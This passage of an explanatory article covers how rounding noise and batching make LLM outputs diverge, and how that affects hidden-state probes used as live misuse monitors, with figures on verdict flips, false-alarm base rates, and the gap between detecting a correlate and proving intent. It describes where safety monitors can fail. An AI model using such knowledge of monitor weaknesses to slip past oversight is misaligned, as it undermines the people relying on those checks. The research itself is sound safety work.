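In an early layer, the distances between the two runs fell into two distinct groups. The distance was around 0.3% of the state's length, the size of a rounding error, when the current tokens matched, and about as large as the state itself when they differed. The gap between runs therefore jumped when a token changed, rather than widening gradually.

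Thinking Machines Lab saw the same thing in longer answers. It sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. Then 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". In total, there were 80 different answers. When the lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

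Near-ties have more chances to change a model's output when it reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In bf16, its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by around 9,000 tokens. Neither varied in fp32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On another test, with 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

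Small differences between prompts should have much the same effect. Two prompts might produce the same first hundred words and then diverge where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. An experiment that records only the next token, as many intervention tests do, can miss this later effect. If the answers diverge late, investigators should also repeat each prompt in several batches, because the batch rather than the prompt might have caused the difference.

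Feeding the whole text of a finished answer back through the model in a controlled setting gives stable states for that answer, and Khatri suggests doing this for monitoring. It removes variation in the text being measured, but it covers only one answer, and the same prompt might have produced others.

### Probes as live monitors

Developers now use probes to watch for misuse while a model is running. Khatri cites work on probes for Google's Gemini and work by Anthropic as examples. Probes add little computation because they reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway.

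To test how numerical noise affects a monitor, Khatri trained probes in one configuration and applied them in others. At the last prompt token, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons. But accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, since new errors cancel out corrected ones. Khatri therefore also compared the verdicts one example at a time:

| Token the probe reads | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed | Where tokens matched | Where tokens differed |
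|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the 20th token, nine times as many of the probes' verdicts changed as one would expect from their accuracy. Almost all the changes came from runs that had produced different text. The probes classified the original message or review, so when two verdicts disagreed, one had to be wrong. If a monitor classified the generated text instead, both verdicts could be right, because the texts differed.

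This is good evidence that a probe reading a fixed prompt can tolerate ordinary rounding noise, but much weaker evidence about how well a safety monitor works. The tasks were spam and film reviews, and the batches were small. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to this noise because they face harder cases and have to keep false alarms rare. With the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of positive cases caught changed by at most 0.34 percentage points between runs. But in a test set of about 1,000, 1% of the harmless examples is only a handful, too few to establish a false-alarm rate for millions of live requests.

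A monitor's false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. Confirming a rate that low requires testing the monitor on hundreds of thousands of ordinary requests, and high accuracy on a balanced test set can't replace that test.

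Even a correct alarm shows only that the hidden state contains a pattern that went with the property in the probe's training data. A request to summarise a novel about fraud might produce a similar pattern to a request for help with fraud. The alarm also doesn't show that the model is acting on what the probe detects. Emneby and colleagues' most accurate probe for birth years used a direction that had practically no effect on the model's answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention, and a monitor that only reads hidden states does not intervene.

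If a monitor only flags conversations for human review, detecting a reliable correlate of misuse may be enough. That correlate is not enough to prove what the model intended.
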